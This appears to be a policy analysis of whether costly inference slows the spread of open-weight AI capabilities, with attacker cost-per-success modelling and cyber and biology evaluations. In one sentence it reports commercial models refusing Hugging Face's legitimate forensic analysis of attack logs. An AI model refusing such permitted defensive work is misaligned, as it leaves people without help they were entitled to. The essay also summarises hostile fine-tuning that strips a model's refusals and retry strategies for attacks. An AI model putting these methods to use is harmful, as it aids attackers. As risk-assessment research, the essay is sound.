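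TRM's score on version 2 is weak evidence of general reasoning, because a method with no learned knowledge of the world did better. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program with no neural network that uses hand-written pattern detectors to search for short rules that fit the demonstrations. It scored 13.33% on the public puzzles of version 2, compared with TRM's 7.8%, and took 30 seconds of CPU time per task.

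General models can also score far below their ability on these tests. Version 3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, puts the solver in small games without telling it the rules or the goal. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored low even though it had already solved long-standing open problems in mathematics. Its scores tripled when OpenAI let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next and condense its history.

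The newest frontier models show the same effect. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on version 3 with ARC Prize's standard harness and 100% with one that preserved its reasoning. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score with the standard harness, 81.2%. Tufa Labs won the offline contest with 72.56%, so purpose-built systems are close to the frontier here too when frontier models use the standard harness. Testing can be expensive. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the earlier GPT-6 Astra cost $26,000 to test and scored 62.7%.

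The disagreement is about which tasks resemble ARC. A small, narrow solver with a modest budget can match a frontier model when the task has a fixed format and comes with solved examples, and engineers have months to build a system for it. TRM and HRM are very weak evidence of how a small language model would use a larger budget on unfamiliar work, because they get most of their ability from training on the puzzles in the test.

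Qwen3.8-27B is more informative on that point, because it is a general open-weight model that ARC Prize tested without a contestant's additions. It scored 22.8% on version 2 at low effort and 42.4% at "xhigh" effort. The higher score beat Claude Opus 4.5's from the previous year at about a fifth of the cost, but was still 42 points below Gemini 3 Deep Think's.

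## Whether costly inference slows the spread of open-weight capability

Qwen3.8-27B overtook Claude Opus 4.5 on the ARC puzzles within about a year, and anyone can download it. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, has argued that access to a model's weights will matter less as AI relies more on inference scaling, because whoever has the weights still has to pay to run them. If so, the cost of inference would slow the spread of both useful and dangerous abilities. Evidence since then suggests this cost does slow people who want to run a model at scale, but does little to stop someone with a few important tasks.

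### Ord's argument

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, considers a future in which training compute levels off at about the scale of GPT-5, while the computation that models use on each task grows a hundredfold. The argument about open-weight models runs as follows:

1. The best performance requires a great deal of inference on each task.
2. Whoever runs the model pays for that inference every time, so few people can afford the best performance.
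3. Inference then makes up most of the total cost, so free weights save their users much less than before.

The same reasoning applies to stolen weights, since a thief avoids the cost of training but not the cost of use.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord said that each generation of GPT models used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before. If developers got the equivalent of two more generations from inference alone, he said, each use would cost 10,000 times as much, and work that might have cost $1 an hour would cost $10,000. Ord used the phrase "bring your own compute" to describe the position of someone who downloads such a model and has to supply the compute to run it.

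Ord's claims are more cautious in the October 2025 report than in the February version, Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). Ord first wrote that inference scaling would make open-weight models much less valuable to their users and also less dangerous, then revised this in October to say that it would "somewhat reduce" their benefits and risks. Ord made the same change to the claim about stolen weights.

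The October version also adds an exception for people who need high performance on only a few tasks, such as finding information that would help them get chemical or biological weapons. They can afford heavy inference on those tasks, which makes more models good enough. The February version mentioned extreme spending on a few tasks only as a problem for rules based on training compute.

Anton Leicht makes a related argument about misuse in *The Politics of Inference Scaling*, an essay written after OpenAI announced o3 but before its release. Many worries about misuse involve people with few resources who would run a cheap local model but wouldn't spend heavily on hardware. If the best results require a large cluster, they have to go through one of the few companies that own such clusters. Those companies have good defenses against misuse, and governments can regulate them and hold them liable.

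Leicht expects this protection to be temporary, because costs will fall and people will be able to run capable models outside the large clusters. Leicht worries that lawmakers will write broad exemptions for open models while the danger seems low, and then fail to update the law in time.

### What free weights save

A rough formula in Ord's report makes it possible to test the claim about savings. Training compute is proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, *D*. The compute for use is proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tasks, *d*, times the tokens per task, *I*. The parameters cancel out, so someone who gets the weights for free saves this share of the compute needed to train and run the model:

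share saved = *D* / (*D* + *d* × *I*)

Ord gives 10 trillion training tokens and 1,000 tokens per answer as typical figures for a GPT-4-level model. The table also includes much longer answers.

| Number of tasks | 1,000 tokens per task | 100,000 tokens per task | 100 million tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99% |
| 100 million | 99% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 100 billion | 9% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |

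Ord's conclusion holds for a company that answers 100 billion questions. A hundredfold increase in inference reduces the share of total training and inference costs it saves by using free weights from 9% to 0.1%. But a group with 1,000 tasks saves 99% even if it uses 100 million tokens on each. The formula leaves out the later stages of training, and including them would slightly increase the savings in every case.

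In the interview, Ord raised the possibility that someone with a lot of compute could greatly improve the results of a small open-weight model, which would worsen the spread of dangerous abilities. Ord answered, without much confidence, that anyone with that much compute could have trained their own model. That isn't true for a small number of tasks. The table shows that using 100 million tokens on each of 1,000 tasks takes about 1% of the compute needed to train the same model.

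Most people would never train a frontier model, so their alternative to open weights is to pay for access to a closed model, whose developer can monitor them, refuse their requests and close their accounts. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) points out that developers permanently lose these options once they publish the weights. Users can often undo a model's training to refuse, and nobody else can see what they do with a private copy. Higher inference costs don't change this, so the money saved understates what the weights are worth to someone who wants to hide what they are doing.

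Defenders can benefit from the same freedom. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) describes how Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, investigated an intrusion by an autonomous agent in July 2026. Its staff wanted AI to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but commercial models refused because the material contained real attack commands. The staff used their own copy of GLM-5.2 instead, which also kept the evidence inside the company.

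### How long a high price lasts

Inference that only a few can afford today may soon be cheap. Epoch AI, in a February 2026 reply to a related essay by Ord, estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 each year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a similar range for the cost of reaching a given benchmark score. At those rates, falling prices would offset a hundredfold increase in cost in two to three years.

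Inference gets cheaper as chips improve, software uses them more efficiently, smaller models match older large ones, and newer models reach the same answer with less reasoning. Epoch AI compared two OpenAI models that scored about 27% on FrontierMath. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens at high effort, while in December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million at low effort. The newer model's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year.

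Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* cites work by Erol and others in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH-500 but only 3.2-fold on AIME 2024. Epoch AI had earlier found that prices per token fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and performance level. Epoch AI now considers that analysis poor evidence on this question, because it doesn't account for reasoning models and because developers may have trained models for the benchmarks.

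Ord accepts that prices fall, and told 80,000 Hours that how fast they fall would determine when an expensive ability reaches society. But Ord expects prices to stop falling at some point, possibly while the best systems still cost too much for almost every task. Epoch AI shares part of this concern, saying that models below some size probably can't become strong general agents however developers train them, and that heavily distilled models seem more brittle than their benchmark scores suggest.

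High inference costs therefore delay the spread of an ability rather than prevent it, at least until prices approach a floor. A delay of two or three years would still help defenders. But the delay applies only to users who could barely afford the old price, and only if the new ability needs a hundred times more inference.

### Distillation

Developers can also run the expensive reasoning once, during training, and store the results in the weights. Ord's argument about open-weight models applies when developers scale inference after release, and he considers the effects of scaling it during training less clear.

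Ord describes a cycle in which a developer improves a model's results with extra inference, trains a new model to produce the same results without it, and repeats the process with the new model. DeepMind used this cycle for AlphaGo Zero, its Go-playing system. The network's quick estimates guided a search through possible moves, and DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search selected.

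The finished system had an estimated rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. The best human players are rated in the low 3,000s. Distillation therefore produced a network that plays at a professional level with almost no computation per move. But the best performance still required heavy inference, since search added more than 2,000 points.

In October, Ord added that the lack of successful attempts to do this with language models was a reason to doubt its usefulness. That doubt applies to repeating the cycle many times, which could make a model far more capable than it was at the start. A single round can still spread abilities between models, and single rounds are common. The Qwen Team trained its smaller models partly on the judgments of larger ones, and Thinking Machines Lab did much the same with Inkling-Small.

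Distillation therefore limits where Ord's argument applies, without refuting it. Ord expects developers to scale inference both during training and after release. To the extent that they scale it during training, anyone who gets the weights also benefits from inference that someone else paid for.

It is less certain how much of an ability survives distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is weaker at attacks than its other results would suggest. The joint tests by UK AISI and CAISI found uneven results. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, beating GLM-5.2, but it never achieved arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The most capable models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. Nobody has tested whether distillation is the cause.

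### How far behind open-weight models are

AISI found that open-weight models have been catching up with closed ones on cyber tasks. Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 trailed closed ones by 6 to 10 months in its internal tests. By July 2026 the lag was 4 to 7 months. If expensive inference were a serious obstacle, open-weight models should have fallen further behind as inference scaling grew.

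The shorter figure comes from 70 tasks that each test a specific skill, with five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The lag was longer on AISI's 32-step simulated attack. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled. Overall, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best models at cyber tasks even when it came out. AISI regards these results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such simulations. It also can't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the cyber skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan.

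Cost does not explain the stall. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 on Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI estimates that the whole attack would take an expert about 20 hours, so a run on Opus cost about $4 for each hour an expert would need. GLM-5.2 got only about a third of the way through, but a user could have afforded many more runs.

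The open-weight models were also cheaper on the tasks that both models in a pair always solved. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

DeepSeek's price is so low because it charges very little for text that is sent again, which makes up most of a long run. In May 2026, according to CAISI, it charged $3.48 per million output tokens and $0.0145 per million tokens of stored input. An attacker who rents chips for privacy would probably pay more, since no other customers would share the machines. AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so its actual costs may have differed. Commey adds that the figures exclude staff, hardware and the work of gaining access to a target.

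AISI also repeated the test of specific skills with its full set of 96 tasks and 50 million tokens per attempt, 20 times as many as before. Each open-weight model still matched the same closed models as in the earlier test. This is the most direct evidence on whether a larger inference budget changes the lag, and it suggests that a larger budget does not, at least over this range. But the test is coarse because new closed models come out weeks or months apart, so an open-weight model could gain or lose some ground without matching a different one.

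### Other measurements of the lag

A single model's measured lag can vary by months depending on the test. DeepSeek V4-Pro was about two months behind by its developer's own figures and five months behind on AISI's tests of specific skills. In April 2026, CAISI put it eight months behind, using nine benchmarks in cyber, software, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, and two of them were not public. The model did particularly badly on those two. It scored 44% on one, a software test, against 78% for GPT-5.5, whereas the two models were only six points apart on GPQA-Diamond.

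Brand and Lambert (2026) note in *Latest open artifacts (#21)* that the gap in CAISI's data has grown over time, which seems to conflict with AISI's finding. But AISI compared open with closed models on cyber tasks alone, while CAISI compared Chinese with American models across five fields. CAISI also says that the American lead has tended to be about eight months, so the gap in capability may have grown while the lag in months did not. That would happen if both groups of models were improving faster than before.

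Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models lagged behind closed models on a general index from Artificial Analysis, using only publicly available closed models.

| Open-weight model | Weights released | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 days |
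| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 days |

These figures show no steady trend. The lag also grows between releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, because no better open-weight model had come out. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the true lag is probably longer.

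Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) did find a trend in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, which divides the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agents. With each new era, the time open-weight models took to match the era's first leading closed model halved. The researchers attribute this to rivals working out the leader's new method, helped by distillation. Their finding is compatible with Raschka's, because open-weight models can match the first model of an era sooner and still stay several months behind the newest one.

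### What these figures say about inference

None of these lags isolates the effect of inference scaling. An open-weight model can match an older model's score through more parameters, better training data, more reinforcement learning, distillation from a stronger model or longer reasoning. Raschka's index combines all of these. Researchers would have to test the same models at several inference budgets to separate the effect of inference from the rest, but AISI reports the result at only two.

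Ivanov comes closer to separating the causes in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, which covers 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. Ivanov measured it on each base model, before the developer trained it to follow instructions and reason.

Scores on Epoch AI's capability index rose by 6.9 points a year among models whose base models had the same perplexity, and by 13.3 points a year among the best open-weight models. The first rate is 52% of the second (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%), so about half of the best open-weight models' progress came from something other than better text prediction. Ivanov is unsure whether the same holds for closed models.

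That half includes both the training that follows the base model and the use of more computation per task. These are hard to separate because the training makes long reasoning productive, so the result is only an upper bound on the share due to inference. The other half of the progress came with base models that predict text better, so open-weight models have not so far followed Ord's scenario of almost no progress in the first stage of training. Ord describes that scenario as one possibility, and it remains possible.

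The leading open-weight models are also large. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), Kimi K3 was the first one larger than the original GPT-4. A lag of two to six months for such models is weak evidence of what someone can run at home.

Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* puts models that fit on a consumer graphics card a year or less behind the frontier. This estimate is based on general indexes, exam questions and users' preferences. The lag may be greater on long tasks, where the leading open-weight models are further behind and heavily distilled models are more likely to fail.

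### From a release to a working system

The lag between two releases also differs from the time a particular person or organization needs to obtain and use a substitute. A state agency might steal a closed model's weights months before any open-weight model catches up, while a small hospital might still be unable to run an open-weight model a year after its release.

Commey models this waiting time for each kind of actor. Every route to a substitute, such as theft, distillation, a middleman who resells access or a foreign release, has some chance of succeeding in any given period. If the routes are independent, their success rates add. For example, if either of two routes alone would take an actor two years on average, having both available reduces the average wait to one year.

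Publishing a model's weights increases access most for people who had no other way to get the capability. In Commey's main example, a sophisticated attacker has a 61% chance of finding a substitute within a year without publication, so publication adds 39 percentage points. A typical defender has a 50% chance and gains 50 points, and a casual attacker with no other route gains 100. Commey chose the underlying rates for illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones.

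Costly inference adds a second delay, between getting the weights and being able to use them. The fewer chips and engineers an organization already has, the longer that delay is. It would most slow the casual criminals in Leicht's argument and small defenders. It would barely affect wealthy attackers, who were already the most likely to have a substitute.

Kimi K3 illustrates the difference. Moonshot announced the model and began selling access to it on July 16, 2026. It published the weights 11 days later and recommended running them on at least 64 AI chips. At half a byte for each of the model's 2.8 trillion parameters, the weights alone take up 1,400 gigabytes and need at least 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Ivanov left the smaller DeepSeek V4-Pro out of the perplexity study because it didn't fit on the available machine.

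Hardware is hardly an obstacle to running small models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b runs in 16 gigabytes of memory, and DeepSeek released six smaller distilled models on the same day as R1. If models of this size gain a capability, a person can use it without renting hardware, and can let the model run for days if the task isn't urgent.

Access to chips therefore affects how much work someone can do with a large model more than whether they can use it at all. A user with a few tasks can rent a cluster for a short time. Ord's argument is strongest for users who want to run thousands of copies at once, which requires a data center. With a fixed number of chips, a hundredfold increase in inference per task cuts the number of tasks that can run at once by 99%. This limit applies equally to the model's developers, people who steal it and people who download it.

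The supply of chips is growing quickly, though. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. At that rate, capacity would take about three years to make up for a hundredfold increase in inference per task. The growth is uneven between countries. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world.

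Export controls on chips can slow the training of new models and limit how widely a country uses the ones it has. As Commey points out, they can't stop a Chinese company from publishing weights it has already trained. Ord expects controls to become less effective as inference becomes more important, because inference can be spread across many smaller sites, which governments will find harder to track than one large data center.

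Leicht argues that countries that buy AI from abroad could once rely on free open-weight models, which needed only modest hardware. If good results require heavy inference, a country without enough chips can download every open-weight model and still depend on foreign data centers for most of its AI use. It can't stockpile results in advance, because each new task needs its own computation.

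## Counting the attacker's budget when judging a small open-weight model

Someone who downloads a small model can run it as many times as they can afford, and nobody can make them stop after a failure. A safety test that gives the model one attempt per task at a standard budget can therefore miss most of what an attacker could do with it. If the model has a 2% chance of succeeding at each task, it would score zero on a ten-task test 82% of the time. An attacker who kept retrying one of those tasks would need 50 attempts on average to succeed.

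Attackers can also change the model and the software around it. In *The “Bubble” of Risk*, Wei compares a model's danger to a bubble that expands as an attacker gains more ways to improve the model, so a single test score describes only one point inside the bubble.

### Cost per success

A simple way to take the attacker's budget into account is to calculate the cost per success:

cost per success = cost per attempt / success rate

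*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) derives the cost per success from the average number of attempts needed for a first success, which is one divided by the success rate if attempts are independent. If the success rate is zero, the cost is infinite.

Suppose a small model costs $0.30 per attempt and succeeds 2% of the time, while a large one costs $12 per attempt and succeeds 60% of the time. The small model needs 50 attempts on average for one success, and the large one needs 1.7.

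| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per success if failures cost nothing extra | $15.00 | $20.00 |
| Cost per success if each failure costs another $1 | $64.00 | $20.67 |
| Chance of success with one attempt | 2% | 60% |
| Chance of success with three attempts | 5.9% | 93.6% |

An attacker who can fail without penalty and can see which attempt worked gets more for their money from the small model. But when the attacker has only one chance, the small model succeeds 2% of the time and the large one 60%, so the small model's low price is little help.

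The small model also loses its price advantage if each failure by either model adds just over ten cents to the attacker's costs, for example in time. The small model fails 49 times for every success, while the large model fails twice for every three successes.

Cost per success is an average, so it doesn't show which model is more likely to succeed within a fixed budget. With $12, an attacker can make 40 attempts with the small model, for a 55% chance of at least one success, or one attempt with the large model, for a 60% chance. The small model still costs less per success on average because the attacker can stop as soon as a 30-cent attempt works, often before spending the full $12.

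### Many interchangeable targets

A limit of one attempt per target matters less to an attacker who doesn't care which target they hit. With one attempt at each of 1,000 similar targets, the small model would succeed against 20 at a total cost of $300. The large model would succeed against 600, but would cost $12,000. For $300, the large model could attempt 25 targets and would succeed against 15.

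An attacker would choose the large model to hit one particular target, but the small one if any target will do, there are plenty of them, and failures have no other downside. Each target's owner faces only a 2% risk from the small model, but the total harm could still be considerable.

Xiao, Killian and colleagues measured costs of this kind in a December 2025 project for Anthropic. They ran GPT-5 once in a simulator on each of 2,849 smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. The runs cost an average of $1.22 each, and GPT-5 found two vulnerable contracts, at a cost of $1,738 per find. The simulated thefts brought in an average of $1,847, for an average profit of $109.

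GPT-5's success rate was 0.07%, which would round to zero in most tests, yet the search earned slightly more than it cost. With only two finds, sampling error alone means the true cost per find could be anywhere from about $500 to $14,000. GPT-5 was also a frontier model at the time, so the experiment doesn't show that a small model could have made a profit. But costs were falling quickly. The median number of tokens needed for a successful exploit fell by 70% across four generations of Claude models.

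### Targets that differ in difficulty

Retrying failed targets raises the average number of attempts per success if some targets are harder than others. *The Retry Tax* (Huang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has a 90% chance of success on half of its tasks and a 10% chance on the rest. One attempt at each task completes half of them, which averages two attempts per success. Nine-tenths of the remaining tasks are hard, so retrying them all once raises the overall average to about 2.5. If the agent had a 50% chance on every task, the average would stay at two.

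Huang found the same pattern in recorded runs of a GPT-5-based coding agent trying to fix 500 software bugs. Allowing up to four attempts instead of one raised the success rate from 59.7% to 70.0% and the cost per success from $0.70 to $1.32. The few extra successes from the fourth attempt cost about $10 each.

An attacker with many targets can avoid this rising cost by trying each one once and moving on, but an attacker who wants a particular target can't. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that the small model has a 4% chance on half the targets and no chance on the others. The cost per success on the attacker's target is then either $7.50 or infinite, and the attacker doesn't know which. How long they keep trying depends on what the target is worth to them, which a test with a fixed number of attempts doesn't account for.

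### What $36 of computation added

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) measured how much an attacker could improve an open-weight model without help from a stronger model or an expert. It tested Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, which has 32 billion parameters, on security puzzles that are solved by finding a hidden string, like those in Cybench. The main test had 36 puzzles from a competition for high-school students. The model solved an average of 58% of them with one attempt of up to 20 turns at each.

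The researchers then compared several ways to use eight hours on an Nvidia H100 chip, which cost less than $36. These included making more attempts, allowing more turns, having the model revise its instructions after a failure, and training it on its own successes. The best result was more than 40% above the baseline, with at least 81% of the puzzles solved. Revising the instructions helped most.

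Extra attempts and turns gave diminishing returns. In long runs, the agent sometimes got stuck and repeated the same command. Training on only 33 successful runs improved the model's results on new puzzles, but training on them for longer made its attempts more alike, so repeated attempts helped less.

Wei and colleagues distinguish between settings that an attacker can reset and settings where failed attempts have lasting effects. Someone studying a copy of a program on their own computer can start over as often as they like, but a login page that locks an account after several wrong passwords prevents this. For the second kind of setting, Wei and colleagues counted only the model's success rate on a single attempt.

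An attacker who gets only one attempt has to do the extra computation beforehand. Training the model or redesigning the agent requires practice tasks and many trial runs, so a small budget achieves little. Most of the benefit of the $36 budget therefore came in settings the attacker could reset, where the model could learn from failures on the task itself.

The puzzles, each with a known solution and a clear sign of success, were much easier than attacking a real system. A 40% improvement amounts to only about eight more puzzles. Wei and colleagues also didn't give a frontier model the same extra budget, so we can't tell whether the gap between the models would narrow. Still, the results show that a single-attempt score can considerably understate what someone could do with a 32-billion-parameter model and $36.

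### Hostile fine-tuning of gpt-oss

OpenAI studied a much better-funded attacker before it released the gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker with technical expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computation, but not enough to build such a model from scratch. It focuses on gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models.

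Training the model to stop refusing dangerous requests cut its refusals to almost zero, and the model kept its general abilities. A released model's refusals are therefore poor evidence of what an attacker could get it to do.

They then trained it on 264 security challenges and tested it on harder, professional-level ones it had not seen. Its score rose by less than the margin of error. Even when the researchers counted a challenge as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeded, no version of gpt-oss beat o3, OpenAI's strongest reasoning model at the time. In five simulated networks, every model they tested, including o3, failed completely without hints.

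Most of the failures reflected general weaknesses in agent work, such as wasting time, misusing tools or abandoning a promising approach too early. The model had already been trained extensively in agent work, which may explain why more security training added little.

Extra sampling didn't close the gap either. Having the model propose several next steps and choose among them added less than four percentage points. The researchers also estimated how much repeating the whole attempt would help, using this formula for the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts:

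1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^α)

Here *p* is the chance of success on one attempt. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. A lower α means they tend to fail for the same reasons, so each repeat adds less. From the fitted curve, the researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones.

They call this a naive estimate. Even at $1 each, 367 attempts would cost $367, which would stop few attackers. Wallace and colleagues think that a well-resourced attacker could make that many attempts in private, for example when looking for flaws in open-source code. But on a live system, needing so many attempts would probably deter anyone who wanted to stay unnoticed.

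### What developers have released since

The comparison with o3 supported OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss because OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which a model could significantly increase existing risks of severe harm. Closed models have since become far more capable. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), Astra is the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance.

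Open-weight models have improved too. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average in their simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (October 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 had completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* also ranks GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models on Epoch AI's cyber index.

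Kimi K3 completed the network attack in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10%, an attacker would need ten attempts on average, which would cost $460 at the $46 that AISI estimated for a full-length run on GLM-5.2. But one success in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 45%, so the average number of attempts needed could be as low as two or as high as 400.

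Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 are much too large for a home computer, so their results don't show that small models have become equally dangerous. The results may also understate what these large models could do. AISI says its tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro probably underestimated both models slightly, because it didn't try to optimize their performance. Estimating the worst case for a new small model would require hostile fine-tuning and repeated attempts of the kind OpenAI used on gpt-oss.

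### Why biology is different

Extra attempts help less in biology because an attacker can't cheaply tell whether an answer is right. A correct laboratory protocol and a flawed one may look equally convincing, and telling them apart takes laboratory work. If checking each answer cost $1,000, the price of the models' tokens would hardly matter, and the cost per success in the worked example would be about $50,000 with the small model and $1,700 with the large one.

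Taking the most common of several answers requires no laboratory check. Wallace and colleagues tried this with gpt-oss on a multiple-choice test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, but using more answers did not improve accuracy. Erol and colleagues found that voting and self-revision rarely justified their cost on ordinary mathematics and knowledge questions.

Hostile fine-tuning improved gpt-oss more in biology than in cybersecurity. Most of the gain came from removing refusals and training the model to use a web browser. The fine-tuned model still fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, and it scored below o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests. Wallace and colleagues note that many harmful capabilities depend more on combining knowledge than on reasoning. That would also limit what longer reasoning can add.

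The voting experiment covers only one way of using extra inference on one kind of question, and most of the biology tests were harmless substitutes for dangerous work. The results therefore don't show how far someone with a laboratory could get by testing a model's suggestions, though the pace of the experiments would limit such a person rather than the price of computation.

### Skill, checking and detection

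An attacker may be limited by skill before money for computation, but agents have made skill less of an obstacle. In an earlier RAND study, people almost never solved the harder security challenges, even with eight hours and the help of 2025 chatbots. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 running in Anthropic's coding agent. The models solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person stepped in only when a process got stuck.

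These were closed frontier models in a ready-made agent. Someone using a small open-weight model might have to set up the agent and guide it more closely. They would also have to spend more time checking its failures.

*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) argues that the cost of running a model is only part of the cost of finding a usable vulnerability. It also warns against judging cost by the one run that succeeded. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found an old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system in a run that cost less than $50. But that run was one of a thousand, and nobody could have known in advance which would find the flaw. Together the runs cost just under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. If "several dozen" means 24 to 48, the average cost per finding was about $400 to $800.

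People then have to check the findings. When Claude Opus 4.6 looked for flaws in the Firefox browser, Anthropic submitted 112 reports, and Mozilla, the browser's developer, accepted 22 as real vulnerabilities. In an illustrative calculation, Pesoli and colleagues show that spending half an hour to two hours of an expert's time on each report would add roughly $250 to $2,500 to the cost of each accepted vulnerability. Even much cheaper checks could change which model an attacker should prefer, since ten cents per failure was enough to remove the small model's advantage in the worked example.

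An attacker must also turn a vulnerability into a working attack. Anthropic spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts to exploit Firefox flaws and got two crude exploits, which worked only because the test version lacked some of the browser's normal protections. An attacker needs an exploit that is reliable and often one that avoids detection. Pesoli and colleagues point out that attackers choose the cheapest reliable route, which may be a stolen password or a deceptive email. In those cases, a cheaper model changes little.

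Detection matters most on live systems, where a defender who responds to the first suspicious action can leave the attacker with only one attempt. The small model trails the large one most when each gets only one attempt. The simulated network that Kimi K3 completed had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Sperisen and colleagues recommend adding defenders to such tests, although this makes them more complex and expensive.

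Cheap repeated attempts can help defenders too. A software company can test its own code as often as it likes without setting off security alarms. Pesoli and colleagues expect that defenders will find flaws more easily, but that there will be too few people to check the reports and fix the software.

### What a new model adds

A model that could help an attacker may still add little to what they can already do. The marginal risk of releasing it is the harm it makes possible beyond what existing models and other means allow. The absolute risk is the total harm someone could do with it.

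Erol and colleagues offer a way to express this difference as a cost. They measure how much a new model reduces the lowest cost per success among all available models and a human expert. If the large model in the worked example is already available, releasing the small one lowers that cost from $20 to $15. If the large model is closed and its developer blocks the attacker, the next best option may be a human expert who charges $500, in which case the small model saves the attacker $485. But if the attacker has only one chance, the small model's success rate is still 2%.

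OpenAI compared gpt-oss with the best open-weight models of mid-2025 for this reason. On most biology tests, at least one of those models already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss. On a set of outside tests, the hostile version of gpt-oss scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek-R1 with web browsing. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release added little risk. They didn't apply hostile fine-tuning to the other open-weight models, so they probably underestimated what attackers could already do with those models.

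The open-weight models already available to attackers are more capable now. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes tests by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models on security and biology tasks and refused none of them. For anyone who can run GLM-5.2, a weaker small model adds little except lower cost. It may add more for someone who has only a home computer and wants to keep their work private.

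Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that when each release is judged only against previous ones, small increases in capability can add up to a dangerous level even if no single release looks decisive. For example, if each of ten releases cut the lowest available cost per success by a fifth, the final cost would be 11% of the original. They therefore recommend considering absolute risk as well as marginal risk before releasing a model's weights.

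## Rules and safety tests that assume a fixed budget

Under some laws, whether a model needs a risk assessment depends on how much computation the developer used to train it. That figure doesn't change with how long a user later runs the model or how often they retry a task. Safety tests have a related weakness because every test stops at some inference budget.

### Thresholds in the EU and California

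The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model enters this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The Commission can also designate a model, even one below this threshold, if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

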